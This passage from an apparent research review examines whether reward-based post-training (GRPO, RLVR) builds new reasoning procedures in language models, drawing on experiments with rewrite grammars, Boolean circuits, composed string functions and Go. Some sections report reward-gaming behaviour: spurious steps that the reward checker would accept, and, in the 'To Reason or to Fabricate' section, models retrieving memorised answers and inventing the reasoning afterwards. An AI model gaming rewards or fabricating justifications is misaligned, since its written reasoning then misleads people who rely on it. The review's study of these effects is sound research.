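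The table shows single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, sampling at low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling achieved 87%. Power sampling's solutions also stayed varied, so it beat GRPO at every $k$ above 1. Karan and Du reported even larger advantages for a Phi-3.5 model, but GRPO was a weak baseline there because it had hardly improved the model's performance on MATH-500 and had worsened it on programming. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster version of power sampling that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations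 of model and test.

Harder problems gave a different result. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling from Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of the model that they had trained with GRPO. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. Many of its long solutions got stuck in repetition or never reached an answer, so the sampler and the 8,192-token limit may explain some of the failure.

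They also tried borrowing from the trained model. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice, and the base model wrote the rest. On 120 AIME problems, this recovered 90% of the gain, as one would expect from Akgül and colleagues' similar experiment. The controls are more informative:

| Method | Pass@1 on AIME (%) |
|---|---|
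| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at the disputed positions | 14.7 |
| The trained model's token at the disputed positions | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5 |

About a third of the gain comes from a single opening word and has little to do with deduction. But strengthening the base model's existing token preferences recovered only half of the gain, even with that opening word. The trained model therefore prefers different tokens at some decisive points, a change that strengthening alone can't reproduce. Using a rule to insert the visible signs of careful thought made the results much worse.

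At 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base and trained models each solved about 61%. The mixture's score is clearly higher than the trained model's and probably higher than the base model's. So the trained model's choices can help on problems it fails to solve by itself. This doesn't establish that training created solutions the base model lacked, because the base model wrote 96% of the mixture's text.

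### What a crossing means for deduction

Deduction requires reliability, which pass@k at large $k$ measures poorly. Suppose a derivation takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the derivation in about 1.2% of attempts, so its pass@256 is about 95%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the model completes the derivation in about 67% of attempts. Pass@256 can rise by only about 5 points, even though the model has become much better at drawing inferences.

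Producing fewer distinct correct solutions isn't a failure of deduction either, since one valid proof is enough. A crossing does count against the trained model when it comes from problems the model now gets wrong in every attempt. If the premises determine the answer, a solution that reaches a wrong answer contains an invalid step or a false premise. A model that repeats such an error in every attempt, even when given the start of a correct solution, isn't following the rules of inference on that problem.

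A trained model can also stay ahead of its base model over many attempts without reasoning any better. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through RLVR. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also planted errors in the reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at all 13 stages of training, with no clear improvement in how well the activity distinguished sound steps from faulty ones.

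## Whether reward can build new inference procedures

When a public model such as Qwen or Llama solves problems after RLVR that it never solved before, outsiders can't tell whether the reward built a new procedure or brought back one the model had learned in pre-training, because they don't know what the pre-training data contained.

Researchers who write the pre-training data themselves can check whether it contains a given kind of inference step. They can also change the data and repeat the experiment. But this approach limits them to small models and artificial tasks.

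### A grammar with checkable steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. A grammar gives each of 20 letters one to three strings that can replace it. Suppose it contains the rules a → bc, b → dff and c → ae. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction replaces a string with its letter. No two letters share a string, so each string always contracts to the same letter.

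The pre-training data consisted of random chains of 5 to 50 expansions and contractions. Each step applied one rule and was written on one line with the old word, the action and the new word. The researchers then picked a letter, expanded it several times and gave the model the goal of contracting the resulting word back to that letter. For example, if they expanded a to bc and then c to ae, the model would start from bae. It could solve this in two lines by contracting ae to c, which leaves bc, and then bc to a.

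The model could write at most 256 tokens per attempt, which is enough at level 1 for a solution that applies one rule per line. Such a solution is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and even longer at levels 4 and 5. Post-training used only levels 1 to 3, and 60% of the problems were at level 1.

The reward was 1 if the lines had the right format, each line started with the word that ended the previous line, and the last word was the target letter. The checker did not compare the steps with the grammar, so a solution that replaced the whole word with the target letter in one invented step would have earned the full reward.

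The researchers did compare the steps with the grammar when they analysed the results, and sorted every contraction into one of four kinds:

| Kind of step | Example | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | ae → c | One rule |
| Macro | bae → a | ae → c, then bc → a |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | dff → b and ae → c, independently of each other |
| Spurious | bff → a | Nothing |

The macro bae → a is valid because ae contracts to c, which turns bae into bc, and bc contracts to a. The model skips the line for bc, which saves tokens. Logicians call such a step a derived rule. It shortens derivations but adds no conclusions that the original rules couldn't reach.

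### From single rules to macros

The base model solved the following numbers of problems, out of 16 at each level:

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The base model scored 0% at pass@1024 on the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. It failed all 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate on these problems was very probably below 1 in 10,000. After GRPO, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on either level, so the ability was new for practical purposes.

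The base model was at a disadvantage, though. It had learned from random chains with no particular goal, and it failed six problems even at level 1. The comparison with RFT is fairer, because RFT started from the same model and used the same problems and reward as GRPO. RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

Early in GRPO training, successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive contractions, and the model became better at these. Macro use began to rise after about 5,000 updates. The discovery of new macros peaked at around 10,000, and by about 12,500 macros outnumbered primitive contractions. Parallel contractions became common later still. By the end, most of the macros the model wrote had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was relying on a stable repertoire rather than finding new macros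 by luck each time.

RFT also led the model to write many steps absent from its pre-training data, but most were spurious. RFT trains the model to imitate every step of a successful solution, including spurious ones, whereas GRPO suppresses steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT would change the model in the same direction as ordinary reward maximisation. This may explain RFT's strong start. The two methods diverge when they make many updates from small groups, which here had four attempts each.

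The sampling method limits how novel the macros can have been. During training, the model drew each token from its five most likely candidates. GRPO could therefore reinforce a macro only after pre-training or earlier updates had brought each of its tokens into the top five.

### What pre-training had to supply

The researchers also varied the pre-training data. A weight $\rho$ controlled how strongly the random chains favoured contractions. If all rules have equal weight and the current word allows $E$ expansions and $C$ contractions, the next step is a contraction with probability

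$$\frac{\rho\, C}{E+\rho\, C}$$

When three expansions and one contraction are available, the probability of choosing the contraction is 1/4 for $\rho=1$ and 4/7 for $\rho=4$, the value used in the main experiment. GRPO never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions at low values of $\rho$, but both appeared earlier and in greater numbers at higher values.

Raising $\rho$ increases both the total number of contractions in the data and the number that occur in a row. To separate these effects, the researchers pre-trained another model on data with about the same share of contractions as the $\rho=2$ data, but with fewer of them in a row. After GRPO, this model behaved much like the one with $\rho=1$. This suggests that contractions in a row mattered, while their overall frequency made little difference.

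This makes sense if a macro is a chained reduction with the middle step left out. A model that has often seen bae become bc and then a only needs to learn to skip the middle step, while one that has seen the same two contractions in unrelated places has more to learn. But a model that has seen few chained reductions may also solve fewer problems at the start, and so get less reward to learn from. The control matches the number of contractions but not the initial success rate, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

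Either way, the result falls between the two extreme positions in the debate. The macros were absent from the pre-training data, so GRPO did more than recover memorised steps. But it built them only when pre-training had included the right kind of practice.

### Macros in a language model

A macro such as bae → a is always the same string in the grammar, so the small model could have memorised each one separately. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger, on Boolean circuits. A circuit is a list of gates, each of which computes a 0 or 1 from earlier values. The model has to simplify the circuit step by step.

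For example, a circuit might contain these two gates, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1":

$$g_1 = B\oplus B, \qquad g_2 = A\oplus g_1$$

$B\oplus B$ is always 0, because $B$ can't differ from itself. A solution with one gate per line first gives $g_1 = 0$ and then $g_2 = A$. A macro skips the first step and gives only $g_2 = A$.

Qwen3-4B's pre-training data probably included Boolean algebra, so the researchers replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens. They taught the model the meanings of these tokens through SFT on examples that eliminated one gate at a time and contained none of the macros they later analysed. They then applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens. They chose new variable names for every problem, so no macro recurred as the same string.

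After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the budget, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27 of the 40 circuits that were one line over the budget, 20 of 40 that were two lines over, 6 of 40 that were three lines over and 4 of 40 that were four lines over. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro. The researchers checked each step with exact Boolean algebra and found that no solution relied on an invalid one, even though the reward did not depend on the steps.

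They also counted how often the model applied each macro correctly on circuits where it could have been used:

| Macro | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| $X\oplus(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X\wedge(Y\oplus\neg Y)\to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X\vee(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X\wedge Y)\vee X\to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The variables differed from circuit to circuit, so the perfect scores in the first two rows show that the model had learned operations that work for any $X$ and $Y$. In the third row, part of the expression is always 0, so it can be dropped. The model applied the same idea to this case, which training had never required.

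The last row is a standard law of Boolean algebra called absorption. It is valid because if $X$ is 1 the whole expression is 1, and if $X$ is 0 both parts are 0. The model never used absorption, and the trick from the other rows doesn't apply to it because no part of it is constant. This failure suggests that the model's successes didn't come simply from connecting the arbitrary tokens with algebra it remembered from pre-training. Absorption is in most textbooks, so a model doing that should probably have used it at least once.

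### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used a public model, Llama 3.1 8B, and controlled the task instead of the pre-training data. They gave meaningless names, such as func_16, to 25 functions that transform strings. One function removes repeated letters and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

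The researchers first taught the model what each function does through RFT on problems with one function. They then trained it with a variant of GRPO that rewarded correct outputs, without showing it the definitions. One copy of the model trained on single functions in this stage and another on pairs. The tests used functions left out of the second stage.

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If it had applied two functions in turn with that accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%. The copy that practised pairs solved 64% of new pairs. Its accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. RFT on pairs reached only 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on problems with three functions.

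The model's errors also changed. Before the second stage, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, and most of the others misread it. After RLVR on pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and its main remaining problem was mistakes in single functions.

The advantage from RLVR also grew with the number of attempts. On problems with five functions, a copy trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points at one attempt and by about 25 at roughly 1,000. Yue and colleagues had found that base models caught up on standard tests as attempts increased, and the gap also shrank here on problems with one or two functions. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies used problems on which the base model already did well with many attempts, so RLVR provided little incentive to learn anything new.

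It is less clear that the ability to compose functions was new to Llama. The first stage used about 116,000 examples with a single function each, which may have taught the model to stop after applying one. RLVR may then have restored an earlier ability to continue. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that composition in a large pre-trained model is hard to distinguish from the amplification of existing patterns.

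RLVR on string functions can also improve performance on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Further RLVR on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RLVR that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although none of this further training involved Countdown. A model that had learned to compose string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. The improvement could come from a new general skill or from a restored habit of working through several steps.

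### When composition doesn't emerge

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result they describe as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with 11 numbers whose names were scrambled. The model had to find either the result of several operations on a given starting number or the starting number that led to a given result. Such problems can be solved by working forward through the operations or backward from the end, and the researchers chose which of these methods to teach the model with SFT.

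The effect of GRPO on harder problems then depended on which methods the model already knew. A model that knew both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it learned which method suited which problem. A model that knew only the forward method went from 57.0% to 58.3% and never discovered the backward one. GRPO did improve known methods, raising accuracy on finding the starting number from 38.9% to 96.0% in the model that knew only the backward method.

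The researchers also joined small problems into chains, where each problem used the answer to the one before. When SFT had included chains of two, GRPO extended the skill to chains of three to five. When SFT had included only separate problems, GRPO brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' result may differ from Yuan and colleagues' because of where training started. Yuan and colleagues' model began with pairs, some of which it could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began GRPO with chains of at least three problems, which their model may never have solved. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that the starting point matters, using string functions like Yuan and colleagues'. On chains of five operations, the model never sampled a correct answer during RLVR, even with twice as many attempts, so it never received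 a reward. After brief SFT on composed examples, only 77% of which were correct, RLVR improved the model steadily.

### Headroom and the edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) systematically varied the starting point for RL. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An attempt counted as correct only if both the answer and the steps were right, so lucky guesses can't explain the results.

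On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts, which left almost no room for improvement. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems the model was trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved. Training on problems the base model could already solve, or on problems far too hard for it, worked less well. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points.

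Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", and suggest that it reconciles the two sides of the debate. Sceptics mostly tested tasks that pre-training had covered well, whereas optimists mostly tested ones it had not. The explanation also fits the string functions, where, at large numbers of attempts, RLVR widened the gap only on the harder problems.

A second experiment tested how little pre-training on a setting is enough for GRPO to extend a skill to it. The generator can write the same arithmetic problem as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers pre-trained models on problems of every difficulty in one setting, but only on simple two-operation problems in the other. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, GRPO on both settings failed to extend the skill to it. At 1%, GRPO succeeded, even on problems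 with 20 operations. Many of the successful solutions to harder problems had a different structure from those in the first setting, so the models were not just reusing old solutions with the nouns changed.

The study also covers mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RLVR that continues next-token prediction on a narrower set of data, in this case problems at the edge of the model's competence. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RLVR beat RLVR alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the computation for mid-training and a little for RLVR worked best on problems just beyond the pre-training range, while the hardest problems benefited from using most of it for RLVR. Next-token prediction on suitable examples can therefore produce some of the gains credited to RLVR, but in this experiment it was a poor substitute on the longest problems.

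### Sudden learning after no success

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a way to teach a model tasks that it never solves at first. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and new types of puzzle, so no solution could have been in the pre-training data. In one type, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern of colours. A version of Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts.

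GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 updates, when still almost no programs passed every test. The researchers then switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the puzzles.

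The researchers call this jump grokking, a term for generalisation that appears suddenly after long training. The final result is impressive, but the jump doesn't prove that the model had a sudden insight. Steady reinforcement of a rare solution can produce the same long plateau and steep rise, because GRPO learns slowly while successes are rare, as in Rad and colleagues' model. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would supply about four successes per update to reinforce.

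Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a complete solution to a harder type of puzzle. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit. It led to near-complete mastery when the easier puzzles involved another kind of pattern matching, but puzzles of the same difficulty about treating colours as binary digits did not help. The model evidently needed components it could reuse, not just a gentler increase in difficulty.

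### Tasks built to reward composition

A sceptic can object that these experiments were designed to succeed. In the rewrite grammar, a model can't solve the harder problems without compressing steps, and Yuan and colleagues trained their model directly on composed functions. Ordinary mathematics problems from the web seldom push a model so strongly to learn new procedures.

However, the design didn't guarantee this result. The token budget required solutions to be short but not valid, and RFT under the same budget produced mostly spurious steps. But the grammar does favour valid steps, because a spurious contraction usually leaves a word that no rule can reduce to the target, and so tends to cause failure. In less tidy tasks, a wrong step may do less harm to the final answer, and the reward would then favour valid steps less strongly.

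The objection is right that the training problems have to require composition. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to update data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single insertions and deletions improved performance on those operations but hardly helped with mixed sequences of them. Training on mixed sequences improved both. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RLVR on two separate mathematical skills usually failed on problems that needed both.

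Training on composed problems also seems to help in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on the separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Although the chains are artificial, they use skills that people want models to have. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the models could have solved the chains before this training, given enough attempts.

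Whether composing old steps counts as real novelty matters less for deduction than it seems. A standard proof system for first-order logic has about a dozen rules, and every valid argument in that logic can be derived by combining them. A model that had those rules and could combine them without limit would need no others.

None of these models combines steps that freely. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had only practised separately. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the motion repeats exactly. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that even the shape of a combination matters. In Countdown, the models learned to build expressions with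 shapes unseen in training, but they mastered balanced ones before deep, lopsided ones. Among expressions with the same number of nested steps, the models remained less reliable on those with most of the work on the right-hand side.

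## The claim that pre-training impedes reasoning

In the controlled experiments, models trained with rewards developed new procedures only from what they had learned in earlier training. This suggests that pre-training is the foundation of a model's reasoning. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training also impedes reasoning, and that developers should use rewards to teach models to reason before training them to predict text.

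### The local-minimum argument

Their argument has four steps:

1. Predicting text ties a model's reasoning to familiar content.
2. This leaves the model in a local minimum, a state that no small change improves although better states exist elsewhere.
3. Later reinforcement learning can't easily get the model out.
4. A model that learned from rewards from the start could therefore become a better reasoner.

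The first step rests on what Han and colleagues call passive data. Most internet text records the results of people's reasoning but not the reasoning itself. A model that reads "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise the answer. If it read "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12", it would have a better chance of learning what multiplication is. Text of the second kind is scarce, so they want to generate it with reinforcement learning. They also cite an experiment in which many models, asked to write Python as if its lists were numbered from 1, kept counting from 0.

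Chan and colleagues claim only that a base model's answers are poor evidence of reasoning. Han and colleagues go further and argue that pre-training does lasting damage to a model's ability to reason.

Han and colleagues rely on an analogy with Go for the later steps. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaZero started from random parameters, learned only by playing against itself, and became the stronger player. Today's language models are trained like AlphaGo, and Han and colleagues suspect that imitating people limits the models in the same way.

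It helps to distinguish three claims about pre-training. The strongest is that a model can do without it. A weaker claim is that pre-training biases what a model later learns from rewards, so the model may settle on a worse method than it could have learned. The weakest is that the content of the pre-training text matters. The fourth step depends on the strongest claim, but most of the evidence is about the other two.

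### Unfamiliar programming languages

To test the first step, Han and colleagues asked six models to write very simple programs in two obscure languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells. This program prints the letter K:

`+++++++[>++++++++++<-]>+++++.`

It sets one cell to 7, uses a loop to add 10 to the next cell seven times, adds 5, and prints character number 75. In Befunge, the other language, commands lie on a grid and execution can move in four directions. The prompts explained the rules of the language and included worked examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

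| Model | Brainfuck: print two letters (10 examples) | Brainfuck: copy five letters | Brainfuck: sort five items | Befunge: print two letters (10 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 9 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| o1 | 65 | 95 | 1 | 93 |

None of the models could write a Befunge program for factorials. These are poor results for tasks that are trivial in Python. But o1, the only model with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did far better than the others in Brainfuck. Han and colleagues think this training probably explains its lead. If so, reinforcement learning after pre-training made o1 less dependent on familiar content, which is evidence against the third step.

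Much newer models also fail when they have to write such programs without tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but no model exceeded 11.2% in the obscure languages with any prompting method. GPT-5.4, given only the documentation, solved 2 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck.

The same model solved 79 of them when it worked as an agent. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let six models edit files, run their code as often as they liked, and submit each solution up to three times. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the Brainfuck problems, while Kimi K2.5 solved only 4. The two best agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. On one problem,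 Opus 4.6 failed with a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, then passed with a generated one of 24,500 bytes. When the researchers forbade generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems and Opus 4.6 solved 27.

These agents did fall back on a familiar language, as the first step would predict. But a correct generator has to follow the unfamiliar language's rules, so writing one transfers a skill, and a good human programmer might well do the same. Even without generators, the agents solved 29 problems, far more than the original 2, so much of the original failure came from having to write long, fragile programs without running them. The models do depend on familiar content, but less than the one-pass scores suggest, and all of them were pre-trained on text.

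### The experiments with Go and vectors

Han and colleagues ran two small experiments on the third step. In the first, they trained networks to play Go on a 9 × 9 board. One learned only from rewards, while another first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then trained with rewards and a penalty for diverging from its earlier behavior. The rewards-only network won 66% of games against the other when the penalty was mild (a coefficient of 0.1) and 92% when it was strict (0.5).

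The size of the effect thus depended heavily on the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that both networks could reach the same strategy with unlimited training and no penalty. They argue that language models need the penalty because without it they would start to write gibberish that still earns rewards. That is a real danger when a trained network assigns the rewards. The danger seems much smaller with answer checkers, since Lambert reports that many developers set the penalty to zero for mathematics.

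The second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about which vector is perpendicular to a given one. There were 100 questions for training and 100 for testing:

| Training | Training questions (%) | New questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 89 |
| Rewards only | 94 | 93 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then rewards | 100 | 80 |

The fine-tuning used answers without reasoning and went through the 100 questions 100 times. Afterwards the model answered immediately, so rewards had no written steps to reinforce. The reward stage lasted only 31 updates and used the strict penalty, so the model had little chance to recover.

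This shows how imitation can block later learning, but the imitation here was SFT, not pre-training. All the versions started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been pre-trained and instruction-tuned. The best result in the table came from a pre-trained model that was trained directly with rewards, without this SFT first.

### Why rewards can't come first

The analogy with AlphaZero breaks down at the start of training. When a Go program plays itself, one side wins, so even random moves produce rewards to learn from. A language model with random parameters writes random tokens. Han and colleagues put the vocabulary of natural language at about 40,000 tokens. The chance of producing one particular ten-token answer at random is then

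$$\left(\frac{1}{40{,}000}\right)^{10}\approx 10^{-46}$$

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in its entire training run. A model with random weights would fail all of them and so learn nothing.

Han and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call reinforcement learning from scratch on natural language infeasible. The same difficulty arises in much simpler settings. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), agents moved around a small grid and earned a reward only for completing a task. Agents without pre-training could not learn the task, whether or not they had "thinking" actions. Even *ZeroHero* (2026), which trains language agents of up to 50 million parameters "from scratch", begins by having them imitate a larger model's successful attempts.

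Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols. With 20 symbols, a random model would produce a given three-symbol answer once in 8,000 attempts, which is often enough to start learning. The tasks would then become harder and the vocabulary larger. To move to language, developers would keep the network's middle layers, where Han and colleagues expect the reasoning skill to be, and adapt or replace the layers that read and write symbols. They also want to store knowledge in a separate memory and give the reasoning network only a little text at a time, so that it has fewer accidental correlations to exploit.

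Han and colleagues support their plan by citing the common practice of training on code before natural language. They also cite a finding that a transformer with random inner layers can learn modular arithmetic even when training adjusts only its embeddings, the layers that convert symbols to and from numbers. Both make the plan more plausible, but they are far from demonstrating that it works. Han and colleagues leave open which tasks to use and how the skill would carry over to language.

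If pre-training mainly trapped models, more of it should also make later rewards less effective, but the opposite seems to happen. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with longer pre-training improved faster under reinforcement learning and ended up better. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewrite grammar, GRPO reliably found shortcuts only after pre-training on suitable chains of steps, though those chains were random rewrites, not solutions. Neither study includes a language model trained from rewards alone. Such a model might have done better still, but the boldest claim remains without evidence.

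### How pre-training steers the rewards

The claim about bias has much better support. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with up to three sets of worked solutions. Each set has a recognisable format: Python programs in TinyGSM, code in another style in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. The researchers then trained the models, mostly with PPO, by rewarding correct answers to GSM8K problems.

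Within one pass through the training problems, a model typically shifted to writing almost all its outputs in a single format. Accuracy rose most during the same period. The dominant format was usually, but not always, the one in which the base model had been most accurate.

In one small model, 62% of the initial solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM became dominant during training. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pre-training data. The new model started with a similar mix, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant and the final model was worse. This is close to what Han and colleagues describe, because training abandoned a better method that was available. The drift penalty didn't cause this, since a stronger penalty preserved some variety and removing the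 penalty gave similar performance.

The billion-parameter models are harder to reconcile with the local-minimum explanation. One of them was pre-trained on the same mixture of data as a small model that had converged on TinyGSM. Before training with rewards, it wrote ordinary-language solutions least often and was less accurate with them than in the TinyGSM format. Yet training with rewards moved it to ordinary language, and it ended up more accurate than the small model. So rewards can also lead a model away from the methods that pre-training made most common and most successful.

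*Echo Chamber* also shows that the gains from rewards depend on the pre-training data. The more often small models had seen TinyGSM, the more they gained. Rewards on GSM8K also raised the billion-parameter models' scores on the harder MATH-500 problems. A model pre-trained on all three sets of solutions went from 33.4% to 43.8%, and one with only TinyGSM went from 4.8% to 9.6%. The two OpenMathInstruct sets, which the second model lacked, include problems modelled on MATH.

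Memorised answers can bias training in a more harmful way. Reinforcement learning problem sets often overlap with text the model has already seen, which Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, call pre-RL data overlap. A model that has partly memorised an answer can earn the reward by retrieving it and then writing a justification.

Researchers selected about 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 medical ones that a model solved at most half of the time. They fine-tuned the model on the answers, adding worked reasoning for only a fifth of the problems, and then applied reinforcement learning to the same problems. On the medical test, accuracy rose from 49.5% after fine-tuning to 61.2% after reinforcement learning. But when a stronger model compared correct solutions of the training problems from before and after reinforcement learning, it rated the reasoning in the later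 ones worse.

Lin and colleagues then looked inside the network with a logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. After reinforcement learning, the answer already had a high probability in early layers, from the beginning of the solution. They also compared two ways of predicting a solution's reasoning $z$ and answer $y$:

$$\Delta=\big[K(y)+K(z\mid y)\big]-\big[K(z)+K(y\mid z)\big]$$

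Here $K$ is based on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to a text, so it is low for text that is easy to predict. A positive $\Delta$ means the solution is easier to predict with the reasoning first, as one would expect if the answer comes from the reasoning.

| Model | Δ on the overlapping mathematics problems | Δ on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| After fine-tuning on answers | 6.1 | 6.9 |
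| After reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 4.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that for about half of the overlapping problems, the model now starts from the answer and makes up the reasoning afterwards. The results are consistent with this but don't establish the proportion. Most of the decline came from fine-tuning, which by design makes answers predictable without reasoning. The final drop is larger on the overlapping problems, but the model also practised those problems during reinforcement learning, so earlier exposure may not be the only cause.

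The researchers simulated the overlap by fine-tuning, so strictly they tested the effect of memorised answers rather than pre-training. Still, pre-training text can contain answers, as the signs of contamination in Qwen's data suggest. A different reward can also reduce the harm. Lin and colleagues generated extra solutions by including the answer in the prompt, and gave full reward only to correct attempts that a judge model preferred to those solutions. Average accuracy on medical tests was 55.4%, compared with 53.0% with ordinary rewards.

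### Rewards for half-trained models

If pre-training gradually traps a model, it might help to start training with rewards earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early such training can work. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they trained one version with GRPO alone, one with SFT alone, and one with SFT followed by GRPO.

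GRPO worked surprisingly early, raising accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after 4 billion tokens of pre-training. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone beat SFT alone and matched the two combined, although it used no worked solutions after pre-training.

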